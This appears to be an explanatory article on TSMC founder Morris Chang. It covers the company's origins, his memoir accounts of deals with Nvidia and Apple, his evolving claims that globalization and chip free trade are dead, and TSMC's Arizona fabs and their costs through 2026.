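# Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, on chips, the end of globalization and AI

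## Who is Morris Chang, and how did TSMC come about?

Morris Chang (Chang Chung-mou, born in Ningbo, China, in 1931) is the engineer who founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987 and chaired it until he retired in 2018. TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Its customers include Apple, Qualcomm and Nvidia, and Nvidia's processors do much of the world's AI computing. These companies have few other suppliers for the most advanced chips, so newspapers still report what Chang says about trade, American factories and Taiwan, even though he reminds interviewers that he has retired when they ask about TSMC's troubles.

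Chang's opinions come from a career in factories, and a few terms make them easier to follow. A fab is a plant that makes chips, building many at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A node is a generation of chipmaking technology; the industry names nodes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs, and a pure-play foundry sells no chips of its own.

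Yield matters most for this story, because processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work. Suppose a wafer costs $5,000 to process and holds 500 chips. At a yield of 80%, the fab gets 400 working chips at a cost of $12.50 each, but at 40% it gets only 200, at $25 each.

Chang's first job, at the electronics firm Sylvania in 1955, was to raise the yield of transistors. Three years later he moved to Texas Instruments (TI), where he stayed for 25 years and rose to run the worldwide semiconductor business when TI was the largest chipmaker. Around 1970 Bruce Henderson, the founder of the Boston Consulting Group, came to Dallas to present a theory called the experience curve, or learning curve, which holds that the more of a product a company has made, the less each further unit costs. In Acquired's *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025), a podcast interview, Chang recalled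 working on the theory for about two years with Henderson's colleague Bill Bain. He said he had refined the idea for chipmaking but had not invented it.

In the usual version of the curve, each doubling of total output cuts unit cost by a roughly fixed share. If that share is 20%, a company that has made four times as many chips as its rival makes them at 64% of the rival's cost. At TI, Chang concluded that a company should set today's price near its expected future cost, accept poor profits at the start, and let the low price bring in the volume that lowers the cost. This approach, controversial at the time, is known as pricing ahead of the cost curve. It works only if costs fall on schedule, which became a problem for TSMC in 2009.

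Chang doubted American chip factories before he founded TSMC. In the early 1980s, he saw TI's factory in Japan reach twice the yield of its factory in Texas. He attributed the gap to the Japanese staff being better qualified and quitting less often. When he failed to recruit a similar workforce in the United States, he concluded that the future of advanced manufacturing was in Asia.

By then his career at TI had stalled. The company had gone into calculators, digital watches and home computers, lost a lot of money on them, and made its chip division serve them. It moved Chang to run the consumer products. In the podcast *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?* (2022), from Brookings, a think tank that TSMC helps to fund, he described the move as being put out to pasture. He quit at 52 and became president of General Instrument in New York, which bought small businesses, improved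 them and sold them. Chang wanted to build a business from the ground up, and he left after about a year.

Officials in Taiwan read about the resignation. One of them, K. T. Li, had known Chang since TI set up an assembly and test plant on the island. In 1985 the officials recruited Chang to head the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a state-backed body meant to make Taiwanese industry more advanced. ITRI had a chip project with hundreds of engineers, and Chang's main job was to turn the project into a business.

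### Why a company with no products of its own

The project was poorly prepared to become one. Chang told Brookings that its engineers worked hard on a limited budget with no competitor to push them, and every year they fell further behind TI, Intel, Motorola and the Japanese. Taiwan was behind in process nodes and had almost no chip design. A normal chip company, which designs, makes and sells its own products, would have needed strength in both. ITRI did have very good yield.

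Chang reasoned that a foundry needs no designers because its customers supply the designs, so of the two weaknesses, the one in design would not matter. The old nodes were still a handicap, but a smaller one than they seemed. The big American firms still sold plenty of chips made on mature nodes, while their best engineers worked on the next generation. They would happily hand over the older chips to a company that offered to make them more cheaply. With that revenue, the new company could hire better people and spend more on catching up than ITRI's fixed budget had allowed.

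Everybody in the industry had expected a weak Taiwanese competitor, but TSMC became a supplier instead. Intel and TI, which would have crushed a rival, became its customers. It helped that Chang had known the people who ran these firms since early in their careers. He and Intel's founders had gone to the same technical meetings and drunk beer together.

For this to last, customers had to believe that TSMC would never turn into a competitor. A chip designer that sends its plans to a foundry is giving away the most valuable thing it owns, and if the foundry also sells chips, it is giving them to a rival. Chang promised that TSMC would design nothing of its own. He came back to the point in late 2026, at 95, in a recorded speech accepting an honorary doctorate in engineering from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. 张 (2026), in *张忠谋复盘台积电起点*, reported the speech for the Chinese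 business outlet Yicai on 7 December. Without trust, Chang said, TSMC would have no business, and many people at the time had thought the model would not work. (TSMC now takes about three quarters of the world's pure-play foundry revenue.)

In 2022 Chang named nodes and design as weaknesses, while in 2026 he named design, marketing and patents. Both times he named high yield as the strength, and in 2026 he added disciplined operations. He was also frank about luck. He had twice failed the qualifying exam for a doctorate at MIT, and he had chosen Sylvania over Ford because it paid one dollar more a month.

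The state was TSMC's largest investor, with a government development fund taking 48.3%. Taiwan's premier, Yu Kuo-hwa, insisted on a foreign partner that knew semiconductors, so Chang approached Intel and TI, as he recounted in TVBS News' *Morris Chang on his legacy, TSMC journey and semiconductors*. He ended up with Philips, the Dutch electronics company, which took 27.6% and supplied production technology and patent licences.

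The model depended on "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory, or fab. Hardly any existed in 1987, but Chang says he saw them coming. In Chang's last months at General Instrument, an entrepreneur named Gordon Campbell asked him for $50 million to start a chip company, then withdrew the request because he wasn't going to build a fab and needed only $5 million. The hosts of Acquired were not fully convinced that Chang had foreseen the change. They pointed out that he had partly credited luck for the timing in older interviews, and that most of TSMC's work in its fifth, sixth and seventh years was still overflow from companies with their own fabs. Chang describes his foresight as "a glimpse", which seems about right.

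Chang also told TVBS News that if he had reached the top of TI, he would have started the same sort of foundry there, and that the world would know it as "TexaSemi". TI had plenty of designers, so the foundry may have been a good idea for a strong company as well as the only business open to a place with Taiwan's weaknesses. What TSMC did in its early years supports only the second explanation.

TSMC took longer to catch up in process nodes, and Chang wanted it to do so independently. In 1999 IBM proposed developing the 130-nanometre generation together. Chang declined because TSMC would have had to send its engineers to IBM, and he thought it would lose the ability to develop a process by itself. UMC, the other large Taiwanese foundry, accepted and, by Chang's account, came to regret it.

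### The second volume of the memoir

Most of the stories people now tell about Chang and his customers come from the second volume of his autobiography, which Commonwealth Publishing released in Chinese on 29 November 2024, 26 years after the first. It runs to nearly 200,000 words and covers 1964 to 2018. About a third is about Texas Instruments and the rest is about TSMC, according to Taiwan News. Chang began writing after he retired and finished at 93, with interruptions for the pandemic and his health. He says in the preface that the book is his autobiography, not a history of TSMC. He told TVBS News that he had left some things out because they would have been too painful to write about.

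The book had no published English edition when it appeared. The Acquired hosts prepared from an unpublished translation and then had Chang retell several episodes aloud, so the details below are mostly his spoken versions. Both the book and the interview rely on his memory of events a decade or more old, and when the hosts asked which chip had first brought Nvidia to TSMC, he had forgotten.

Chang remembered a letter that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sent him in 1997. Huang wrote because TSMC's San Jose office had ignored Nvidia, which then had 50 or 60 employees and was close to bankruptcy. Chang was irritated with his salespeople and called Huang on his next trip to California. Within two or three years, Nvidia was one of TSMC's five biggest customers.

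In 2009 TSMC and Nvidia were close to arbitration. Chang had stepped down as chief executive in 2005 but remained chairman, and his successor, Rick Tsai, was struggling with the new 40-nanometre node. Yields were low, and Nvidia, perhaps the largest customer for that node, was losing time and money. TSMC's quality manager insisted that the company was not at fault, so Tsai had offered Nvidia nothing. TSMC had also promised customers price cuts, and its prices were falling faster than its costs. Tsai had dismissed 600 or 700 people because of bad performance reviews, and some of them protested outside Chang's home. Chang returned as chief executive in June.

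Chang spent close to half of his first month or so on the Nvidia dispute, working out a sum he thought fair to both sides. Then he invited himself to Huang's house for pizza and salad. After dinner, in Huang's study, he offered "more than $100 million" and gave Huang 48 hours to accept, with no bargaining. Otherwise they would go to an arbitrator. Huang accepted within two days. DIGITIMES's *40nm crisis*, a commentary on the same chapter, puts the package at hundreds of millions, which is less precise than anything Chang said in the interview.

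Reports from 2009 support the outline of Chang's account, but they show that the yield problems continued after the payment had settled who would bear the loss. Sung and Shen, in *TSMC 40nm yield issues resurface, CEO promises fix by year-end*, reported that Chang was still pledging to solve the problem within the quarter. LaPedus (2009), in *Analysts*, reported that Nvidia was telling investors in November about limited capacity and poor yields at TSMC, months after TSMC had said that the trouble was largely over. LaPedus also noted that some customers were doing better, whereas Chang remembers everybody suffering. The judgment of Tsai comes from Chang, who replaced him.

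DIGITIMES goes further and blames the 40-nanometre node for the decline of Nvidia's rival AMD, whose share of the graphics chip market fell from 45% to under 20%. The node alone seems unlikely to explain such a large fall, especially since it hurt Nvidia as well.

Chang's next decisions probably mattered more to TSMC than the settlement. At TI he had repeatedly asked to raise research spending from 4.8% of revenue to 5.5%, and his superiors had always refused. At TSMC he fixed it at 8%, even in recessions, so that the research director would never have to argue for it again. The researchers told him that the next node, 28 nanometres, would be the "sweet spot". In 2010 Chang raised capital spending to almost $6 billion, from the usual $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year. Alarmed directors called the company's general counsel before the board met. Chang admits that he never convinced them; he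 told them that he was responsible for running the company and that they should let him go ahead. The smartphone boom then filled the fabs. Chang said he had not foreseen that either, though he hoped his business development people had.

Apple approached TSMC in November 2010 through Terry Gou, a cousin of Chang's wife Sophie and the founder of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones. Gou rang Sophie to say that he was coming to dinner with somebody from Apple. The guest was Jeff Williams, a senior executive, who wanted TSMC to make Apple's chips and said that Apple would let it earn a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) of 40%. TSMC was already earning 45%, but Chang did not mention that. He was disappointed that Williams wanted 20-nanometre chips. That node was a half step between the 28-nanometre node TSMC was about to start producing and the 16-nanometre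 node it planned next, and TSMC did not have enough researchers to develop two nodes at once.

Chang took the business anyway, though only half the volume Apple asked for, and borrowed to build the capacity. Williams suggested scrapping the dividend to pay for more capacity. Chang refused because about a third of his shareholders cared seriously about the dividend and the share price would have dropped.

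In February 2011 Williams called to pause the talks for two months because Intel's leadership had approached Tim Cook, who was then running Apple day to day. Chang says he was not very worried, because Intel no longer frightened anyone as it had in the 1990s. A month later he flew to California to ask Cook about it. Over lunch in a cafeteria, Cook told him not to worry, because Intel "just does not know how to be a foundry". Chang thinks Cook was referring to service. In his view, a foundry responds courteously to every customer's requests, even the crazy ones, and Taiwanese computer makers who bought Intel's processors had told him they neither liked nor trusted the company. Chang is the only public source for Cook's remark, which favors TSMC.

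The detour let Samsung get ahead of TSMC. Having lost the 20-nanometre order, Samsung went straight to the next generation and got there first, and Apple gave it the first orders. Chang had counted on reusing most of the new equipment for that work, and he called the news a real shock. Williams flew to Taiwan and promised that Apple would buy from TSMC as soon as it was ready. TSMC was ready about half a year later and won most of the business. The episode is some evidence against the theory that customers avoid a foundry that competes with them, since Samsung was Apple's chief rival in phones and Apple still used it while it had the better node.

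Before Chang's memoir was published, it made headlines for revealing that he had once asked Jensen Huang to lead TSMC. Focus Taiwan's *Morris Chang's book reveals he once asked Jensen Huang to lead TSMC* (2024) drew on the table of contents, which lists a section in the last chapter, on succession, about Chang asking Huang in 2013 whether he was interested in becoming chief executive. According to Semafor's *TSMC founder Morris Chang reveals chip industry intel in new memoir* (2024), Chang asked twice and Huang declined. The idea was less strange then than it sounds now, because Nvidia was worth about $9 billion and TSMC $91 billion. Chang already had three internal candidates, whom he had made joint chief operating officers the year before. When he retired in 2018, two of them took over, Mark Liu as chairman and C. C. Wei as chief executive. At an award ceremony in 2023, a year before the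 offer became public, Huang spoke warmly of Chang and said that without him and TSMC there would be no Nvidia. Those remarks confirm their friendship, but the account of the offer comes only from Chang.

The book also deals at length with Intel, according to Chen and Chen's *TSMC founder Morris Chang comments on leadership choices*. Intel was in crisis when Chang launched the book in Taipei on 9 December 2024. Pat Gelsinger had left as chief executive only days earlier. Chang told the audience that he had been friends with Intel's founders, Gordon Moore and Bob Noyce, but that Gelsinger had "seemed to be hostile" to TSMC. Chang thought Intel's board was looking for a new strategy and a new chief executive at the same time, "which is very hard".

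Former Intel directors were meanwhile arguing in print over whether the company should split its factories from its design business. Chang told TVBS News that neither side fully understood the experience curve. He did not explain why, but the curve suggests that fabs with few outside customers would give any owner little production volume to learn from.

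## What did Chang mean by saying that globalization and free trade are dead?

TSMC prospered by selling to everybody. Since 2022, Chang has said in a series of speeches that it no longer can, and that the open trade that made this possible is dead or dying. News stories usually shorten this to "globalization is dead". But from speech to speech he changed both what he described as dead and how far he thought it had declined, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

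Chang's earliest version of the claim was only about TSMC. At the end of the Brookings podcast in April 2022, a host asked whether the company could keep serving customers on both sides of the world's political divides, including in mainland China. "No," Chang answered, "but I hope it will change." TSMC was already under orders not to supply Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He said the good days of serving everybody in the world "are gone" and that he hoped things would not get worse. Six months later the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

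Chang broadened his subject to the world economy in December 2022, at a ceremony in Phoenix, Arizona, for TSMC's new factory. According to an unofficial transcription by the newsletter Interconnected, he said, "Globalization is almost dead. Free trade is almost dead." He added that many people still wished they would come back, but he didn't think they would "for a while". Interconnected complained that no Western news outlet had covered the speech. *Quote of the day by TSMC founder Morris Chang* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) was still repeating the line on the technology site TechRadar in November 2026. Chang qualified his claim with both "almost" and "for a while", though the second qualification tends to be left out.

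By March 2023 Chang had dropped the "almost", but only for chips. He was speaking with the historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, at a forum in Taipei hosted by CommonWealth Magazine. Reports conflict on what he said about free trade. Bloomberg's *Chip Globalization Is Over and Sanctions Work, Says TSMC Founder* reports him saying that in the chip sector globalization is dead and "free trade is dead". The Reuters story carried by TechCentral quotes him as saying that free trade is "not quite that dead, but it's in danger". Focus Taiwan's *U.S. chip ban on China to affect global industry* (2023) also has "in danger", while NTD's *TSMC Founder* (2023) has "not completely dead, but it is getting there".

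Butler (2023) posted notes live from the audience that probably explain the difference. In them, Chang says that free trade is dead, then a few sentences later calls it "slightly less dead, but in danger". It looks as though he overstated the point and then corrected himself, and Bloomberg printed only the first statement. Live notes are less reliable than a recording, but three news outlets reported the softer version, so it is safer to attribute that one to him.

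Chang gave his fullest explanation on 4 July 2023, in a speech to a Taiwanese business association. *I saw "de-globalization" at Semicon China* (Huang, 2023) gives the speech's title as "Redefining Globalization". According to DIGITIMES, Chang saw globalization as based on comparative advantage, the principle that each country should concentrate on what it does relatively best and trade for the rest. For chips, this meant that American companies designed them and Taiwanese, Japanese and Korean companies manufactured them. He said this arrangement had weakened after China began to subsidize its technology industry heavily and set a goal of self-sufficiency in chips by 2025, which prompted American countermeasures.

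Chang then gave the definition of globalization that he thought governments now used. A country lets its companies seek profits abroad and lets foreign goods and services in, provided neither harms its national security or its technological and economic leadership. Wu (2023) reported the same definition for Reuters in *TSMC founder*, along with Chang's question to the audience: "But can this still be considered globalization?" According to Taiwan News, he left them to answer it.

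His own answer is easy to guess. The exception for security is fairly narrow if it covers weapons, but an exception for current or future leadership could cover almost any product worth competing over. A government that reserves the right to block all of those products has committed to little free trade. China had given an example the day before by announcing export controls on metals used to make chips.

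In October 2023 Chang spoke about chips again at TSMC's sports day, the annual event where he addresses the staff. In *TSMC founder warns of changing landscape for semiconductors*, Wang (2023) translates him as saying that globalization, "especially for semiconductors", had become obsolete. The Taipei Times (2023) gives a milder version, in which he said that globalization and free trade were on the decline.

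Chang made his most definite statement at the same event a year later, on 26 October 2024. "Free trade of semiconductors, particularly the most advanced semiconductors, has died," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *TSMC Faces Severe Challenges as Free Trade Falters, Founder Says*. In *TSMC sports day*, Chen (2024) also reports the claim as limited to semiconductors, especially advanced processes. Other reports left out this restriction. Taiwan News reported Chang as saying that globalization and global free trade had died, and Taipei Times' *TSMC founder touts company's global role* opened with the death of "trade globalization".

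Chang went from saying "almost dead" in Phoenix in 2022 to "has died" at the 2024 sports day, but his subject narrowed from world trade to chips, especially the most advanced ones. His speech on redefining globalization was an exception, since it was about the world economy again. Applying the 2024 wording to world trade attributes to Chang a stronger claim than he made on either occasion.

### How an American rule stops a Taiwanese factory

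At the March 2023 forum, Chang cited the embargo on China and the Entity List, the US government's list of organizations to which exports need a licence, as evidence that globalization was dead. On its face, the list should matter little to TSMC, because the company makes most of its chips in Taiwan and can sell them to a Chinese customer without shipping them through the United States.

In 2020, the US government extended its rules on Huawei to foreign factories. Bloomberg reported that any chipmaker using even the tiniest amount of American technology now needed US government approval to do business with Huawei. Advanced fabs depend on American equipment and software, so TSMC could not ignore the rule, and it stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020. China had at one point provided about 20% of TSMC's sales while Huawei was a customer. By October 2024, that share had fallen but was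 still more than 10%.

A ban like this hurts foundries in particular. A company that designs its own chips can sell them to someone else when it loses a buyer, but a foundry makes its customers' designs, so it has to find another company with another design to fill the same machines. TSMC could keep Chang's promise never to compete with its customers, but like any foundry, it could not guarantee that a foreign government would let it deliver their chips.

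The rule also makes a foundry answerable for where its chips end up. In October 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another customer, which Bloomberg did not name, were in Huawei products. It halted shipments to that customer around mid-month and notified the American and Taiwanese governments. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. That may be true of its own deliveries, but a foundry may not know who will use the chips a customer orders. Chang gave his "has died" speech less than two weeks after the shipments stopped, and neither he nor the executives mentioned the matter that day.

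Controls on chips have so much force because production is so concentrated. Bloomberg put TSMC's share of the world's AI accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models, at 99%. A Chinese designer whom TSMC turns away therefore has almost nowhere to go except a Chinese factory. Miller said at the forum that people use the word "globalization" for an industry that sells everywhere but manufactures in very few places. According to Miller's book, Taiwan makes almost 90% of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. On this view, chip production was never very global, but customers anywhere used to be free to buy from the few places that do it best, and that freedom has ended.

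Chang saw new competitors as a second threat to TSMC. Under free trade, buyers go to the cheapest good supplier, usually TSMC. When governments put security first, they will pay for factories at home, even expensive ones. In his October 2023 speech, he mentioned the Japanese island of Kyushu and Singapore as possible rival sites. Chen reports in *TSMC founder Morris Chang sounds alarm on shrinking competitiveness amid eroding globalization* that Chang thought this emphasis on security could, over 20 to 30 years, wear down TSMC's advantage.

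Customers would pay as well. Chang told the 2023 forum that chips had become ubiquitous because they kept getting cheaper. According to Butler's notes, he said a transistor, the tiny switch that chips are built from, once cost $2 or $3 and now cost perhaps a billionth of a dollar. He expected the spread of chips to slow considerably or stop if costs rose. The claim that it might stop seems too strong, because even a doubling of the price would undo only a very small part of that fall, though it could certainly hold back products with thin margins.

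### Why Chang supported the curbs anyway

Chang supported the American controls, even though he had built his company on open markets and expected closing them to do much harm. He told the same forum that he had "no quarrel" with the effort to slow China's progress in chips, and then that he "certainly" supported it.

C. C. Wei, who was running TSMC, was less comfortable. In the same month as Chang's Phoenix speech, Wu (2022) reported Wei's warning about the dangers of excessive export controls in *TSMC CEO warns of weakening trust among countries after U.S. blacklists Chinese companies*. Wei had customers to lose, while Chang had retired and was also speaking as an American. Chang has been a US citizen since 1962, and at the Asia Society in New York in October 2023 he called the United States "my country" and "still the hope of the world" (Taipei Times, 2023).

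At that event he also came closest to connecting the two opinions. He said decoupling "will ultimately slow down everybody", but that its immediate purpose was to slow China, "and I think it's doing that". The statements are compatible if what matters is the gap between the two sides. Suppose the controls delay the United States and its allies by one year and China by five. Everybody is then further behind than under free trade, but the allies' lead has grown by four years. Anyone who cares mainly about how fast chips improve should call that a loss, but people who fear what China might do with equal technology may think the delay is worthwhile.

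Chang seems to belong to the second group, though with regret. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the same month, he said that without national security "we will lose everything", then urged both sides to avoid even a cold war, according to MIT News' *Morris Chang '52, SM '53 describes the secrets of semiconductor success*. He ranks security above trade, but that doesn't mean he thinks trade is worthless.

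The position depends on the controls working, and the evidence from those years is mixed. In March 2023 Chang said China's chip manufacturing technology was at least five or six years behind Taiwan's. That September, Huawei showed off a phone with a new Chinese-made chip, and American officials tightened the restrictions the next month. In late 2024 Huawei was preparing to mass-produce its most advanced AI chip at SMIC, a Chinese foundry, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the restrictions were making it hard to produce enough of them. The controls evidently did not stop Chinese chipmaking, but they do seem to have limited how many advanced chips China could make, and Chang had claimed only that they would slow China down.

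At the forum, Chang also questioned how much chip manufacturing the United States needs for national security. He wondered aloud what the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidizes chip plants, was meant to achieve. If the aim was only to guarantee essential supplies for national security, he guessed that perhaps 2% of manufacturing would be enough, and the United States already had 11%. He wasn't similarly sceptical about export controls and proposed no limit on them. That leaves a gap in his argument, because governments can use national security to justify too much in either policy.

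### Has trade ended, or moved?

The political scientist Joseph Nye responded to Chang by name in *Is globalization over?* in April 2023. Nye (2023) argued that the rivalry between the United States and China might disrupt economic arrangements but would not sharply reduce human interdependence. He expected technology to keep driving globalization by making distance matter less. He also cited the pandemic and climate change, which tie countries together whether they like it or not, and concluded that globalization "just may no longer be the kind we want."

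This is a fair reply to the Phoenix speech, in which Chang didn't limit his claim to chips. It is less relevant to the later versions. The spread of a virus across borders is globalization in Nye's sense, but it doesn't help a foundry that is barred from shipping to a customer.

A more practical objection is that companies are redirecting trade away from China rather than giving it up. A reader on the forum SemiWiki, commenting on a repost of the March 2023 Bloomberg story, wrote that trade and investment with China were falling but that "China does not equal globalization". TSMC, the largest seller of advanced chips, is fairly good evidence for this. It lost Huawei as a customer and China's share of its sales shrank, but in October 2024 it was still heading for record revenue because other customers wanted AI chips.

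Chang's narrower claim survives the objection because it is about permission to trade, and trade in chips can grow every year while governments decide who may buy them. In December 2025, for instance, TechCentral reported that China would get Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI accelerator, but only with a payment to Washington. A sale on those terms is still trade, possibly a large one, but it is not free trade. The example also suggests that "embargo" can be too simple a word, since a government that controls a sale can relax the terms as well as tighten them.

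Chang has claimed less about trade outside chips than the headlines suggest. At the Asia Society, he said he could see decoupling in the chip sector but did not know about other sectors, according to the machine-made transcript published with *台積電張忠謀和阿里巴巴蔡崇信同台 談到地緣政治左右為難 對領導人的建議 彩蛋是NBA* (2024). Others have been quicker to generalize. *張忠謀預言「全球化已死」成真！ 李淳：3年後浮現供應鏈分散效益* (王, 2026) presented Chang's prophecy as having come true, based on an August 2026 talk by Lee Chun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank. Lee said the United States was decoupling faster than any other country, and expected the benefits of more dispersed supply chains to appear in about three years. But dispersed supply chains still cross borders, so his forecast is at least as consistent with trade being rerouted as with globalization being dead.

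At a summit in Taiwan four days after the 2023 forum, the chair of Pegatron, an electronics manufacturer, predicted that the spirit of free trade would return once international relations improved, according to FTV News' *Tech leaders weigh in on 'globalization is dead' remarks by TSMC founder* (2023). In 2022, Chang had also left room for a return. He hoped that things would change and said only that free trade would not be back for a while. By 2024 he no longer talked about its return, and told TSMC's staff that their challenge was to keep growing without it.

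## Why did Chang call US chipmaking an "exercise in futility", and what has happened since?

Governments that no longer trust trade to supply them with chips can pay for factories at home, a policy called onshoring. In April 2022 the United States was preparing to do this, and TSMC was already building a fab in Arizona at the US government's urging. When the hosts of the Brookings podcast asked Chang what obstacles onshoring faced, he predicted it would be "a very expensive exercise in futility".

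Chang said that American chip output would rise "somewhat", but argued that the effort was futile because the extra chips would cost too much to compete on world markets with chips from factories like TSMC's.

Chang's first reason was the loss of manufacturing talent. By his account, the United States had plenty of it in the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s, as Taiwan does now, but engineers then moved to better-paid work in chip design, finance or internet companies. Chang put the turning point at about 1980, after banking deregulation had begun, when business school graduates who might once have joined General Electric or IBM were going to consulting firms or Wall Street. He thought the change was good for the country, which had most of the world's best chip designers, and bad only for making chips there.

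Chang's evidence on cost came from TSMC's first American factory, WaferTech. He called it the Oregon plant, though it is in Camas, Washington, near the Oregon border. For 25 years TSMC had changed the managers and engineers and sent people from Taiwan to help. The plant's performance improved, but the same product still cost about 50% more to make there than in Taiwan, presumably because the Taiwanese fabs were improving too. WaferTech made a profit, though much less than a Taiwanese fab did, so TSMC kept it but did not expand it.

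Suppose a chip sells for $200 and costs $100 to make in Taiwan, for a gross margin of 50%. If making the same chip in America costs 50% more, or $150, the margin falls to 25%. The American plant would have to charge $300 to get back to 50%, and customers could still buy the Taiwanese chip for $200.

Washington was then discussing subsidies of tens of billions of dollars. Chang said they would not be enough, but he did not say what would be. A grant can pay for a building, but WaferTech's unit costs stayed higher year after year, and a subsidy meant to offset them would have to last as long as the gap did.

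Chang's argument is weakest where it generalizes from one plant to a whole country. WaferTech had about a thousand workers, and Chang said Arizona would be bigger and much more advanced. TSMC never expanded WaferTech, so the plant stayed small, which may have helped keep its costs high. Chang also didn't break the 50% down into wages, materials and construction, so it is hard to tell how much of it a larger plant could avoid.

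Chang was not neutral either. TSMC helps fund Brookings, and subsidized American fabs could take business from TSMC. But he was also criticizing a factory that his own company was building.

Chang attached a condition to his forecast: "I'm assuming that there will not be any war." He repeated it when he again called onshoring futile. The opening of the Taipei Times report (2022) mentioned the futility, the shortage of talent and the high costs, but left out this condition.

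### From Camas to Phoenix

Chang told more of WaferTech's history on 6 December 2022, at the ceremony for the new Arizona fab where he also said that globalization was almost dead. According to Interconnected's transcription, he had dreamed of building fabs in the United States when he founded TSMC, probably because most of his life until then had been American. TSMC broke ground in Camas in 1995. The factory's technology was up to date, and the company expected its costs to be close to Taiwan's, an expectation Chang had called "extremely naive" in the podcast. The factory ran into problems with costs, people and culture, and Chang said "the dream fulfilled became a nightmare fulfilled". TSMC needed several years to resolve these problems, and Chang postponed his dream of building fabs in the United States.

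This time Chang expected success. TSMC had hired almost 600 engineers in the United States and sent them to Taiwan for a year or more of training, alongside about as many Taiwanese engineers. It would have more than a thousand trained people before the fab made its first wafer. Chang also said the project had help from the federal, state and local governments. The event marked the arrival of the first machines, which he called "the end of the beginning", and he cautioned that a lot of hard work remained.

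The newsletter Interconnected took the training as a sign that TSMC could not find enough qualified people in America. It also said TSMC was doubling the salaries of engineers it moved from Taiwan and shipping in as much equipment as it could because local suppliers didn't have enough. These preparations made the fab more likely to succeed but also more expensive.

Chang had probably not changed his mind since April. In the podcast he was discussing whether American chips could compete on cost, and in Phoenix whether TSMC could get this fab to work. He did not say in the speech that Arizona would match Taiwan's costs, and Interconnected cited his estimate that chips made there might cost "at least 50% more". But he had dismissed government help as too little in April, and now he gave it as a reason for confidence. The presence of the president and several of TSMC's biggest customers may partly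 explain that change.

Joe Biden was more hopeful about American manufacturing at the same ceremony. Biden (2022), in *Remarks at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Facility in Phoenix, Arizona*, said that the country's share of world chip production had fallen from more than 30% to around 10%, and asked where it was written that America couldn't lead the world in manufacturing again. Chang had said in April that the people who would do the work had found better-paid jobs.

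### What TSMC has built in Arizona

TSMC first planned to spend $12 billion in Arizona. It raised the figure to $40 billion at the time of the ceremony, later to $165 billion, and in July 2026 to $265 billion. When an analyst on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) asked when the new capacity would arrive, C. C. Wei, now chairman as well as chief executive, said the schedule would depend on the market. The $265 billion plan therefore has no full timetable, and TSMC has spent only part of the money.

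Some reports now give a higher total for TSMC's US investment. When President Trump visited the site on 4 December 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported a further $100 billion and a potential total of $365 billion. But *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (Focal News, 2026) reported that TSMC confirmed the total was still $265 billion. The larger figure seems to count July's addition twice.

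Sources also differ on what the 12 plants include. Chen (2026), in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, counts 12 fabs and a research center. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) also gives a total of 12, but includes packaging plants, which turn finished chips into parts that customers can install.

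Only one of the fabs is making chips for sale. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, that fab has been making 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. Biden had said commercial operations would begin in 2023.

In January 2026 TSMC moved the start of mass production at the second fab, which will make 3-nanometre chips, from 2028 to the second half of 2027. Wei said American customers had pressed for the earlier date, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). By October TSMC had finished the building, was installing equipment and expected to start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张雅琦 of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

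TSMC's third Arizona fab, for 2-nanometre and 1.6-nanometre chips, is due to receive equipment from September 2027, and workers were preparing the ground for the fourth in July 2026, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC broke ground on the fifth during Trump's visit. The company's video about the expansion opens with Chang's 2022 line about his dream of American fabs, according to a Taiwanese news report, 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026).

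If the yield claim is right, it is the best evidence against a strong version of the talent argument. Chang blamed the workforce for the low yield of TI's Texas factory, but TSMC's Arizona workforce now appears to match Taiwan's. The claim comes from a city celebrating the investment, but large orders make it more believable. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives the 100 million figure for Apple alone.

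TSMC has shown that it can run an advanced fab in Arizona, but not that American chipmaking has revived or that the country has recovered the talent it lost. TSMC trained its first American engineers in Taiwan and brought Taiwanese engineers over to work with them. *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, November 2026) still described restoring the lost expertise as complicated.

### What the chips cost

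Matching Taiwan's yield doesn't mean matching its costs, because each wafer may still be more expensive to process in Arizona.

TSMC's Arizona site is profitable. It made its first profit in the first quarter of 2025, according to Bank of America figures published in August 2026 by ITHome, a Chinese technology website. In the second quarter of 2026, the Arizona site had record revenue of more than NT$40 billion, a little over 3% of TSMC's total, and a profit of less than NT$19 billion, a little under 3% of the company's profit.

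A profit of nearly half of revenue is consistent with Chang's 50% cost gap, because TSMC's margins have grown so much. The company's gross margin was 67.7% in that quarter, which means a chip that sells for $200 costs about $65 to make. Raising that cost by 50%, to about $97, would still leave a margin of nearly 52%. The profit figure may also include some benefit from government support, so it is a poor guide to the size of the cost gap.

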